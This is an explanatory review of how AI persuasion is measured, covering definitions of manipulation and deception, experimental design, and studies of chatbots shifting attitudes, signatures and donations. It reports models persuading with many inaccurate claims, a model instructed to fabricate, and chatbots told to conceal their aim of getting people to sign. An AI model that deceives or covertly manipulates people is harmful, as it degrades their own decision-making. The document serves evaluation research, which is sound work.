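# Measuring AI persuasion and influence beyond opinion change

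## What persuasion evaluations measure

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI system can change what people think or do by communicating with them. In the most common design, people rate their agreement with a statement on a numbered scale, talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. The rating measures an attitude, meaning a person's evaluation of a claim, a policy, a person or a group. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that most published tests measure only attitudes. People who try to influence others usually want more than a changed rating, such as a signature, a payment, a delayed decision or a volunteer staying at home.

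The volunteer is a real case, reported in *Does Party Competition Affect Political Activism?* (Hager, Hermle and colleagues, 2020). Before a national election, a large Western European party emailed its supporters a survey, and 1,417 of them answered. A randomly chosen half were told, truthfully, that 56 percent of the main rival party's members planned to canvass, that is, to knock on voters' doors. Most supporters had guessed a much lower number. The party's smartphone app then recorded who canvassed over the following eight weeks. The share was 16 percent among supporters who had not seen the figure and 4.6 percentage points lower among those who had, a fall of roughly 30 percent. In a small follow-up survey two months after the election, the supporters who had seen the figure were also less confident that their own engagement would make a difference.

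That message did not criticise the party. A supporter might rate the party 6 out of 7 both before and after reading it, but then stay at home. A before-and-after opinion survey would record no change for this supporter, even though the party had lost a canvasser.

Opinion and activity can certainly come apart. In Hong Kong, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend an antiauthoritarian protest. According to their paper, *Persistent Political Engagement*, those students were more likely to attend a protest a year later, while their political beliefs and preferences had not moved. (An incentive is a stronger tool than a message, so the result does not establish that words alone can do this.)

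### Persuasion and its neighbours

The definitions here follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), by a group based mostly at Google DeepMind. Influence is the broadest term. Persuasion is the use of communication to influence what someone believes or does, in a way the person can at least in theory resist. Its two forms are rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it presents someone with an incentive they cannot resist, such as an imminent threat of bodily harm.

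Suppose someone wants the canvasser to stay at home. Showing her genuine polls that indicate her district is already safe is rational persuasion. Exploiting her guilt about leaving her children for the evening is manipulation. Falsely telling her that the organisers have cancelled the event is deception, and threatening to have her beaten up is coercion.

Nudging means arranging a person's choices to make one more likely without removing any. A sign-up form with "not available this week" already ticked would nudge the canvasser. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss nudging techniques, such as defaults and framing, as changes to the "choice environment" rather than as a separate category, and consider some of them manipulative. Philosophers disagree about which ones are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a surgeon who quotes a 90 percent survival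 rate rather than a 10 percent fatality rate because patients then agree more readily, and reports no consensus on whether this is manipulation.

Everyday definitions of manipulation and deception also require intent, which is hard to attribute to a language model. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a way to avoid this problem by defining deception as any output that leaves people with false beliefs. This definition does not distinguish accidental errors from falsehoods that appear only when a model's instructions or rewards favour them, so Jones and Bergen call the latter strategic deception. A researcher can test for strategic deception by changing the incentive and checking whether the false statements appear or disappear, without settling whether the model intends anything.

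A true but selective and frightening message is harder to fit into these categories. The rival party itself might send the canvasser the 56-in-100 figure to scare her, leaving out that the figure describes plans, which are a poor guide to actual canvassing. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) reports a companion experiment in the same campaign, in which 49 percent of supporters said they would canvass but the party's app recorded only 12 percent doing so.

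The message could count as deception under a definition based on what readers come to believe. Every word is true, but a reader who concludes that 56 in 100 rivals will be on the doorsteps has probably acquired a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues list fearmongering among manipulative strategies and define it as exaggerating or fabricating a danger. The figure on its face does neither. They also list cherry-picking, but under the choice environment, which they rank as a lower risk than manipulative strategies. An appeal to fear is not necessarily manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. Under one family of theories it discusses, an emotional appeal is manipulative when the emotion does not fit the situation.

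The omission seems the better guide. A canvasser deciding whether to go out needs the missing number, and a version that included it could still frighten her while leaving her able to weigh the threat.

Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line separates rational from manipulative persuasion when a speaker selects facts to support a case, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Two research teams could therefore read the same transcripts, draw the line in different places and publish different rates of manipulation. A count of how many canvassers stay at home would not depend on where they drew it. The label also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative practices.

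### How a randomised experiment works

Suppose 40 percent of people sign a petition after talking with a chatbot. That figure is weak evidence of the chatbot's influence, because some of them would have signed anyway. To measure the influence, a researcher needs to know how many would have signed without the conversation, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without it.

A randomised experiment gets round this with a second group. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults online, and a computer assigned each one by chance either to a persuasive conversation about a real petition or to a comparison group. Chance takes no account of age, politics or generosity, so in large samples the groups start out alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure. The comparison group also talked with an AI model, on neutral subjects such as recycling or antibiotics.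 Both groups therefore spent time chatting with a machine, and only one of them heard a case for signing. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages:

treatment effect = share who signed after the persuasive conversation − share who signed after the neutral one

In the second of two studies, with 9,950 participants, the effect was 19.7 percentage points. About 20 of every 100 people who had the persuasive conversation signed when they otherwise would not have, though the experiment cannot identify which ones.

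The meaning of a persuasion effect depends on the comparison group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The models raised more for charity by 14.7 percentage points of a £1 bonus, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 points. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. The 14.7 points are an advantage over skilled people, while the 19.7 points are an advantage over small talk.

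Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If people annoyed by the chatbot leave early, the results from those who remain will overstate how persuadable the whole group was. In the petition study, 2.9 percent of participants left after assignment, too few to explain an effect of nearly 20 points.

Preregistration guards against measuring ten things and reporting only the one that changed, because researchers publish their outcomes and planned analyses before they see the data. In the canvassing experiments, for example, both teams named three behavioural outcomes in advance: whether a supporter canvassed at all, on how many days, and at how many doors. In one experiment, news of the rival party's effort reduced the share who canvassed at all but had no clear effect on days or doors. In the other, supporters who learned that more of their own side planned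 to canvass than they had thought knocked on 38 percent fewer doors, though the estimate had a wide margin of error, and the share who canvassed at all barely changed. Reporting only the outcome that changed would have made each result look more consistent than it was.

### Efficacy, propensity and impact

Efficacy is how far a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour when instructed to. The petition experiment measures efficacy. Propensity is how often a model attempts persuasion, or uses manipulative tactics, under given instructions. Researchers can measure it by counting tactics in transcripts, but the result means little without knowing what instructions the model was given. Efficacy and propensity need separate tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently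 predict success.

Impact is the effect a model has in the world once people deploy it. It depends on who uses the system, whom they reach, and what else those people hear. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that AI models beat expert humans in experiments but puts their persuasive ability, broadly construed, between that of a median person and a median professional. The main reason is that visible effects outside the laboratory look smaller than the experiments suggest. This judgement rests on scattered evidence, which may miss hidden influence. Linch also argues that laboratory studies may understate the danger, because ethics rules stop researchers, but not malicious users, from letting a model lie freely.

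### From exposure to collective effect

The path from a message to its consequences has six steps: exposure, engagement, belief, intention, action and collective effect. The canvassing experiments measured several of them. The party's email reached its supporters (exposure), but only 5.6 percent of the emails sent led to a survey response (engagement). Supporters who read the figures revised their estimates of how many others would canvass (belief). About half said they would canvass themselves (intention), and about one in eight did (action). The collective effect would be a change in votes or seats. Volunteers across the national campaign reached 1.65 percent of households, so even a sharp fall in door-knocking might not have changed the result.

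Persuasion can lead people who already agree with a cause to act on it, without changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and changed behaviour mostly among people who did.

The outcomes in the sections that follow sit at different points on this chain.

| Outcome | Place on the chain | What it is |
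|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Belief | A person's evaluation of a claim, policy, person or group |
| Decision | Between intention and action | A choice among options, including the choice to wait |
| Action | Action | Something a person does, such as signing or paying |
| Trust | Engagement and belief | Willingness to depend on a source or institution that could let one down |
| Morale | Intention and action, over time | Willingness to keep up effort towards a shared goal under hardship |
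| Deterrence | From belief to an action that never happens | Holding back because of what the act is expected to cost or achieve |

A test at one link shows nothing about the next without further evidence, and the best evidence comes from studies that measure both links in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for attitudes and signatures, comparing 15 versions of a persuasive conversation in one study and 8 in another. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions, the studies could have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, a developer who used effects on attitudes to identify the most dangerous version would have had little reason to expect that version to also be the best at getting people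 to sign.

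## Attitude change and how it is measured

Agreement ratings are easy to misread, but they are cheap to collect and work for almost any topic, so researchers can use them to compare many models on many issues.

### The before-and-after design

The attitude experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* follow the usual pattern of measuring attitudes before and after an attempt at persuasion. Each participant considered one of ten British policy proposals and answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The average of the three answers was the baseline rating. Software then randomly assigned the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation, in which ChatGPT-4o talked about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and six turns, with one message from each side per turn. Afterwards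 the participant answered the same questions again, and the researchers asked the questions a third time some months later. Other studies replace the conversation with a static text, usually one short message written by a model.

The treatment effect is the change in the persuaded group minus the change in the control group:

treatment effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

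Suppose the treated group's average moves from 50 to 60 and the control group's from 50 to 51. The effect is (60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9 points. The control group's change is subtracted because answers drift when people rate the same thing twice. Someone who gives an unusually low rating the first time will tend to give a higher one the next, even without any persuasion in between. If a study recruited only opponents of a policy and had no control group, this drift would look like persuasion.

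A different set of participants would have produced a slightly different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one such set to another. It depends on the size of the groups and on the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual ratings spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25 and 500 people in each group, and using only the second ratings,

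standard error = √(25²/500 + 25²/500) ≈ 1.6 points

The 95 percent confidence interval reaches about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 5.9 to 12.1 points.

Most of the spread in the second ratings comes from opinions that people already held when they arrived. The baseline rating lets the researcher take much of that spread out. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, a regression that predicts the second from the first leaves 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of the variance unexplained. The standard error shrinks by the square root of that share:

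adjusted standard error = 1.58 × √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.95 points

The interval is now 7.1 to 10.9. Without the baseline question, the study would have needed almost 1,400 people per group to get an interval this narrow.

Regression also handles unlucky draws better than subtraction does. Suppose that the treated group had happened to start at 51 and still finished at 60. Ignoring the baseline gives an effect of 9 points, and subtracting it gives 8. But with a correlation of 0.8 and an equal spread in both ratings, people who start one point above average tend to finish only 0.8 points above it. Regression therefore removes 0.8 of the head start and gives 8.2. (At correlations below 0.5, subtracting the baseline makes the estimate noisier than ignoring it.)

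In the expert-persuader experiments, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, which provide less information about canvassers in general than conversations with 975 different canvassers would. The researchers' model accounts for this, and for participants who came back to discuss several issues. Between 4 and 5 percent of matched participants left before giving a second rating, and in two of the three attitude studies fewer left the AI conversations than the human ones. The researchers therefore recalculated AI's lead as if this imbalance had inflated it as much as possible, and found that it shrank but stayed above zero.

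### From parity to a lead over experts

As late as May 2025, the pooled evidence showed no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It divided each difference between AI and humans by the standard deviation so that results on different scales could be combined. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which would be half a point on the 100-point scale above, and it could not be distinguished from zero. Chance did not explain about three quarters of the variation among the results, so the average concealed real differences between them.

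That result is now mostly of historical interest because five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested single messages rather than conversations. Two asked people how effective they found a message instead of measuring attitude change. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the seven studies, cautions that people can think better of a message without changing their minds about its subject.

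Later experiments concentrated on conversation, including those that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran around elections in three countries. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Experiments on policies usually report shifts two or three times as large, perhaps because people have firmer views of a famous candidate than of a proposal they have rarely thought about. The chatbots' errors were also uneven. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread "uneven inaccuracies" even under instructions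 to be truthful.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with the kind of video that campaigns already buy. They tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people on the persuader's side afterwards, compared with a placebo group, most of whom watched a video unrelated to politics. On immigration, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

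The minimum-wage comparison is weaker. A technical fault left the advertisement blank, so Chen and colleagues used a figure from their own earlier study. In that study, the advertisement moved opinion by 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted the sample to resemble the new one. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, more than either figure, but the reweighting roughly doubles their lead. Exposure was also unequal on both issues, since the median chatbot wrote more than 600 words, far more than anyone can speak in a minute.

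In the second experiment, in November 2025, the pooled effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The order was the same on both issues. Because the margins of error are wide, only the gap between Claude and Grok is reasonably secure, and mainly on the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise. All four models had larger effects when arguing for the liberal side. However, each participant heard the case against their starting view, so only opponents of the policies heard liberal arguments and only supporters heard conservative ones. The models may be better at liberal arguments, or the opponents may have been easier to persuade.

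*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a stronger human benchmark than advertisements or the anonymous online workers in some earlier comparisons. Its researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues by vote and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The researchers also hired professional canvassers, who had a median of around 10,000 career conversations. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

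| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were one and a half times as persuasive as ordinary workers. Still, no person's estimated effect in the first two studies was above the AI average.

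Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching. For eight hours they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's attitude, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their effect rose by about one point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

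In the first study, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

### Information, true and false

The obvious explanation for the AI's persuasive advantage is that it says more. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

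The coaching result fits this account if every doubling of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies that they started with about three. Going from 3 claims to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, and the AI led the uncoached debaters by 6 points in that study, so each doubling would add about 1.7 points. Coaching supplied about 0.6 of a doubling, which should add about one point, and the measured gain was one point.

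The supply of facts explains the slowed-down AI's results less well. The AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Under the limits, participants also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, so the supply of facts was not the only thing that changed. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

Other evidence on information comes from three earlier experiments in Britain, in which 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers varied the models' instructions and their post-training, the additional training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. One post-training method used a second model, trained on 56,283 past conversations to predict which replies would persuade, to pick the best of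 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of openly available Llama models by 2.3 points and made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Making a model ten times larger raised the effect by an estimated 1.6 points. Instructions to argue with facts and evidence were the most effective of the eight sets tested. Tailoring messages to the individual had a smaller effect than post-training or good instructions.

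Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. An automated checker rated 466,769 claims and judged 81 percent of them accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, the checker rated 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an average effect of 15.9 points, and almost 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

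The experiments suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing many claims rather than the reason the models persuade. A model explicitly instructed to fabricate was no more persuasive than the same model arguing with information in the ordinary way. Falsehoods do not seem to carry a penalty either. In the expert-persuader experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

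Chen and colleagues reused the information instructions from the 707-issue experiments word for word and found no overall benefit. The instructions helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect was 20.3 points with them and 17.4 without, but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate each conversation for ten tactics. The use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people's attitudes changed, while suggesting a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship. This is only a correlation, since a model may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded. Still, the results cast doubt on adding facts as a general way to make models more persuasive. A safety test that uses the same instructions for every model may overstate how persuasive some models are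 and understate it for others.

Results also differ on whether conversation persuades people more than a single message. In the British 707-issue experiments, talking with a model persuaded people more than reading one message from it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive exchanges were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic message. The studies by Argyle and colleagues were much smaller, and small studies can easily miss a gain of a few points, so the British result deserves more weight.

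### How long the change lasts

In the 707-issue experiments, part of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The expert-persuader study surveyed 2,782 of its participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

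About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the humans' effect, but both figures are too uncertain to establish that the AI's effect fades more slowly. Psychologists expect opinions to fade sooner if people had no time to think of objections when forming them. The AI's effect showed no sign of fading sooner than the humans' effect, which counts against the suspicion that long, rapid messages might persuade people by leaving them no time to think of objections. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, although people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human.

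How much the fading matters depends on how long the effect needs to last. Someone trying to sway a vote can talk to people the day before, so it doesn't matter if the effect disappears months later. A government hoping to make a population permanently more favourable to a policy would need to repeat the conversations, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

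### What an average shift can hide

A participant who has just spent 14 minutes hearing the case for a policy can guess which way the researchers expect the rating to move, and may adjust their answer to match. This is a demand effect. A control conversation on a neutral topic removes drift and any effect of simply chatting with a machine, but it does little to correct for demand effects. Control participants have no hint to follow, so any wish to please the researchers shows up only in the treated group and inflates the treatment effect.

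Politeness is less likely to distort comparisons between persuaders. The AI and the debaters argued for the same positions, to people who did not know which kind of partner they had, so politeness should have raised both sets of ratings. It could more easily explain part of the AI's effect relative to the control group than its 4.6-point lead over the debaters. However, participants could probably guess when their partner was an AI, since it could write 294 words in under a second and they found the slowed-down AI noticeably more human.

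Guessing the purpose can also make people resist persuasion. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hölbling and colleagues describe the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory that people who recognise an attempt at persuasion may resist it or reinterpret the message. The 3.9-point shift towards Harris could therefore overestimate or underestimate the AI's effect.

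Researchers usually address worries about demand effects, where participants give the answers they think are expected, with a delayed follow-up. The expert-persuader paper argues that politeness can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, which are good evidence that some of the original 12.9 was real. The other 11 points may have been real opinion change that faded or polite answers that participants did not repeat, and the follow-up cannot distinguish between the two. A more direct test would be to tell a random half of participants which result the researchers expect and compare their ratings with everyone else's.

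Ceilings cause a different kind of error, because a person who starts at 95 can rise by only five points. In the expert-persuader experiments, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of starting views and 3.7 among those three quarters of the way up. The researchers suspect that lack of room to rise explains part of the difference. A model tested on popular policies will therefore look weaker than the same model tested on contested ones. Researchers can choose issues with middling support, as the 707-issue team did in its first conversations, and can report effects separately by starting position. The most persuasive combinations in those experiments moved people by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among those who had initially disagreed.

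The average also doesn't show who moved. A rise of 10 points could mean that a hundred supporters all went from 70 to 80, with nobody changing sides, or that 20 opponents went from 30 to 80 while the other 80 people stayed where they were. Counting the people who switched sides distinguishes these cases. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

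Counting conversions can miss changes in attitude. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then reduced the answers to support or no support. If a whole group moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", this method registers no effect, although the group has shifted 25 points on a 100-point scale. If a fifth of the group instead moves from neutral to "agree", the method gives an effect of 20 percentage points, while the average on the 100-point scale rises by only five. The 20.3 points that chatbots achieved on immigration and the 12.9 points in the expert-persuader experiments are therefore not on the same scale, and the larger number need not reflect stronger persuasion.

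Neither measure captures confidence. Two people can both answer 70 when one has held the view for years and the other formed it ten minutes ago. A conversation might also leave someone at 70 but far less sure, which would be a success for anyone who wanted that person to hesitate. Asking separately about certainty before and after the conversation would address this. The 707-issue study collected confidence ratings beforehand in two of its experiments, but used them to tailor the messages.

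In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object to defining success as short-term attitude change. They point out that communication researchers see persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and includes behaviour, lasting changes of belief and new habits of looking for information. They study the use of chatbots against false beliefs, and draw on transcripts from a 2024 experiment with DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. DebunkBot reduced belief on average, but some participants dismissed it as naive or gullible, a few lost their tempers, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

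Wardle and colleagues worry that such people may have left with stronger beliefs. An average could hide this. If 80 people move 15 points towards the chatbot's position and 20 move 10 points away, the mean shift is still 10 points towards it. However, the transcripts show anger rather than hardened beliefs, and Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how often persuasion backfires. Existing data could help settle whether this happened. If more people move sharply away from the chatbot's position in the treated group than in the control group, some of the treated people's beliefs have hardened.

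Wardle and colleagues also object that a randomised trial cannot control its own treatment, because the model writes a different conversation for every participant. This matters less than they suggest for the basic result. Human canvassers never repeat themselves exactly either, and random assignment still gives the average effect of meeting one. But the variation does matter a good deal when applying the result to another model or set of instructions, as the opposite results for Claude and GPT-5 show. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to publish their full instructions and model versions, and to test several variants.

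One proposal is to keep randomised trials for detecting effects and add interviews, transcript analysis and records of whether people check what a chatbot tells them. Two participants may both move their attitude rating from 40 to 55, one because they looked up a claim and found it sound, the other because they assumed a computer would know. The second participant might have moved just as far for a false claim.

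## Actions such as signing and donating

A behavioural outcome is something a participant does, such as signing a petition or donating money, rather than an opinion they report. Moving an opinion slider from 40 to 55 takes almost no effort, so a participant may do it out of politeness. The same person may be unwilling to sign or donate, which takes at least a little effort or money. Researchers therefore tend to put more trust in outcomes that require more of the participant.

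### From stated intentions to money

Stated intentions are the easiest measure to collect, but they are predictions about behaviour. They can show that a message made an action more appealing, though many people never follow through, such as the party supporters who said they would canvass and then did not.

Clicking a link or a "like" button takes about a second. It shows that a message got someone's attention or approval, but it is a weak guide to what the person would give up. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, let Americans both "like" charity appeals and donate to them, and the correlation between the two was only 0.26 in one experiment and 0.31 in another.

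Signing under one's own name associates a person with a cause and usually brings more emails from the organisation behind it. But people either sign or don't, so a signature can't distinguish a lukewarm supporter from a devoted one. Researchers can measure degrees of commitment by counting how much of a tedious task someone completes, although people also differ in how much they mind tedium, which adds noise. Donations are easy to quantify and involve a clear sacrifice, but in most experiments the money is a small bonus that the researchers have just given participants, who may part with it more easily than with their own savings.

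Demand effects are weaker when an action takes effort or money, but they don't disappear. A paid participant who has spent several minutes with a chatbot urging them to sign a petition may sign just to be obliging.

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs, willingness to sign and donations in the same experiment. About 3,600 people in Britain, the United States and India either talked about a public policy with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read flip cards with arguments for one side. Among people who started on the opposite side, 46 to 49 percent changed sides after talking with the model, depending on its instructions, compared with 31 percent of those who read the cards. About 39 to 40 percent were willing to sign a petition for the side the model favoured, compared with 34 percent. Just under 15 percent agreed to donate some of their bonus, compared with 12 percent, a difference that was not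 statistically significant.

So few people donated that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Its results therefore don't show that the model's influence stopped when money was involved. Combining the two groups that talked with the model gives a rise of 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.9. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive.

The petition and the non-profit were both fictitious, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to check. The signing figure is therefore closer to a stated intention than to a signature. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so only people who ended up agreeing with the position the model argued for could sign a petition supporting it. Some of the increase in signing must therefore come from people changing sides rather than from people becoming more willing to act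 on what they already believed.

### The petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions and offered each participant the same petition regardless of what they thought of it afterwards. They ran two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total. Some people took part in both, which gave 17,950 sets of responses. Each study used eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and pig welfare.

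Participants first rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then talked with a model for about seven minutes. In four out of five conversations, the model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing this aim. Afterwards, anyone who wanted to sign had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

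| Action | Cost to the participant | Effect, September 2025 | Effect, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Name, email address and future emails | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Sending charity money to the petition's sponsor rather than elsewhere | None | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Giving away part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | Money | +4.9 points of the bonus, or about 8p | Not measured |
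| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3p a click | Tedium | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The charity-switching task offered GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, as the alternative. The task measures loyalty to a cause more than willingness to sacrifice, because participants lost nothing either way.

The effects on tasks that required money or effort look modest. The extra clicks were worth about 7p, and that effect lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the conversation raised donations by 12p, or about 4 percent of the average bonus. The effect in pence therefore grew with the bonus, at least up to £4.

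The larger signing effect in March is not clear evidence that models became more persuasive in six months, because the researchers had also changed two of the petitions and most of the instructions. In March they gave the models one of eight strategies:

- *Emotional activation* used vivid images and a sense of injustice.
- *Implementation intentions* helped the person plan when, where and how to act.
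- *Identity labelling* treated the person as someone who acts on their values.
- *Commitment escalation* moved from shared values to an explicit pledge.
- *Anticipated regret* asked how the person would feel if they did nothing.
- *Issue information* supplied facts and evidence about the cause.
- *Impact information* supplied facts about what one person's action achieves.
- *The combined strategy* described all of the above and let the model choose.

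All eight strategies increased signing, by amounts ranging from 16.2 points for issue information to 23.7 for the combined strategy. Implementation intentions raised it by 21.2 points and commitment escalation by 20.6. Each strategy had only about 1,000 participants, so the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be chance. Whether a person had a persuasive conversation at all mattered more for signing than which strategy was used. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour this way may be getting people to engage, since their participants were paid to do so.

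### Do changes in attitude predict signatures?

The correlation of 0.05 between effects on attitudes and effects on signing comes from the September study, which had 15 versions of the conversation (five models, each given three kinds of instructions). The correlation of 0.18 comes from the eight strategies in March. Neither can be distinguished from zero.

These studies could have detected only a strong relationship. With 15 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and with eight points it has to exceed about 0.71. If the true correlation were 0.5, the September study would have had roughly an even chance of detecting it, and the March study about a one-in-four chance.

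Noise makes detection harder still. Each effect is an estimate, and errors in the estimates usually pull a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between versions that reflects real differences rather than chance. In the March study's published results, the test for differences in signing among the eight strategies gave a value of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7 on average. Roughly (22.4 − 7)/22.4, or 69 percent, of the variation was real. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √0.69, or about 0.42, even if the attitude effects contained no noise.

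The September study had only about 430 people per version, which makes each signing estimate uncertain by roughly two points. If the true effects varied between versions by about the same amount, the reliability would be 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.49. That would just miss the threshold. (The formula assumes that errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Here the same people supplied both, so a version that happened to draw unusually agreeable participants could score high on attitudes and signing alike, which would push the correlation up.)

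The narrow spread of effects also lowers the correlation. All eight strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. A study that also included weak strategies would probably find a higher correlation, because those strategies would change neither attitudes nor behaviour. The result therefore applies to comparisons between persuasive conversations that all work fairly well.

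Finding no evidence of a link does not establish that there is no link. The 95 percent confidence interval for the September correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, and for the March correlation from about −0.60 to 0.79. Both intervals are consistent with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong one. To show that the correlation was within 0.2 of zero, researchers would need around 100 versions, each with enough participants to measure its effects well. Hackenburg and colleagues accurately report "no evidence of a correlation" in their abstract, but elsewhere they call the two kinds of change uncorrelated, which 23 data points are too few to establish.

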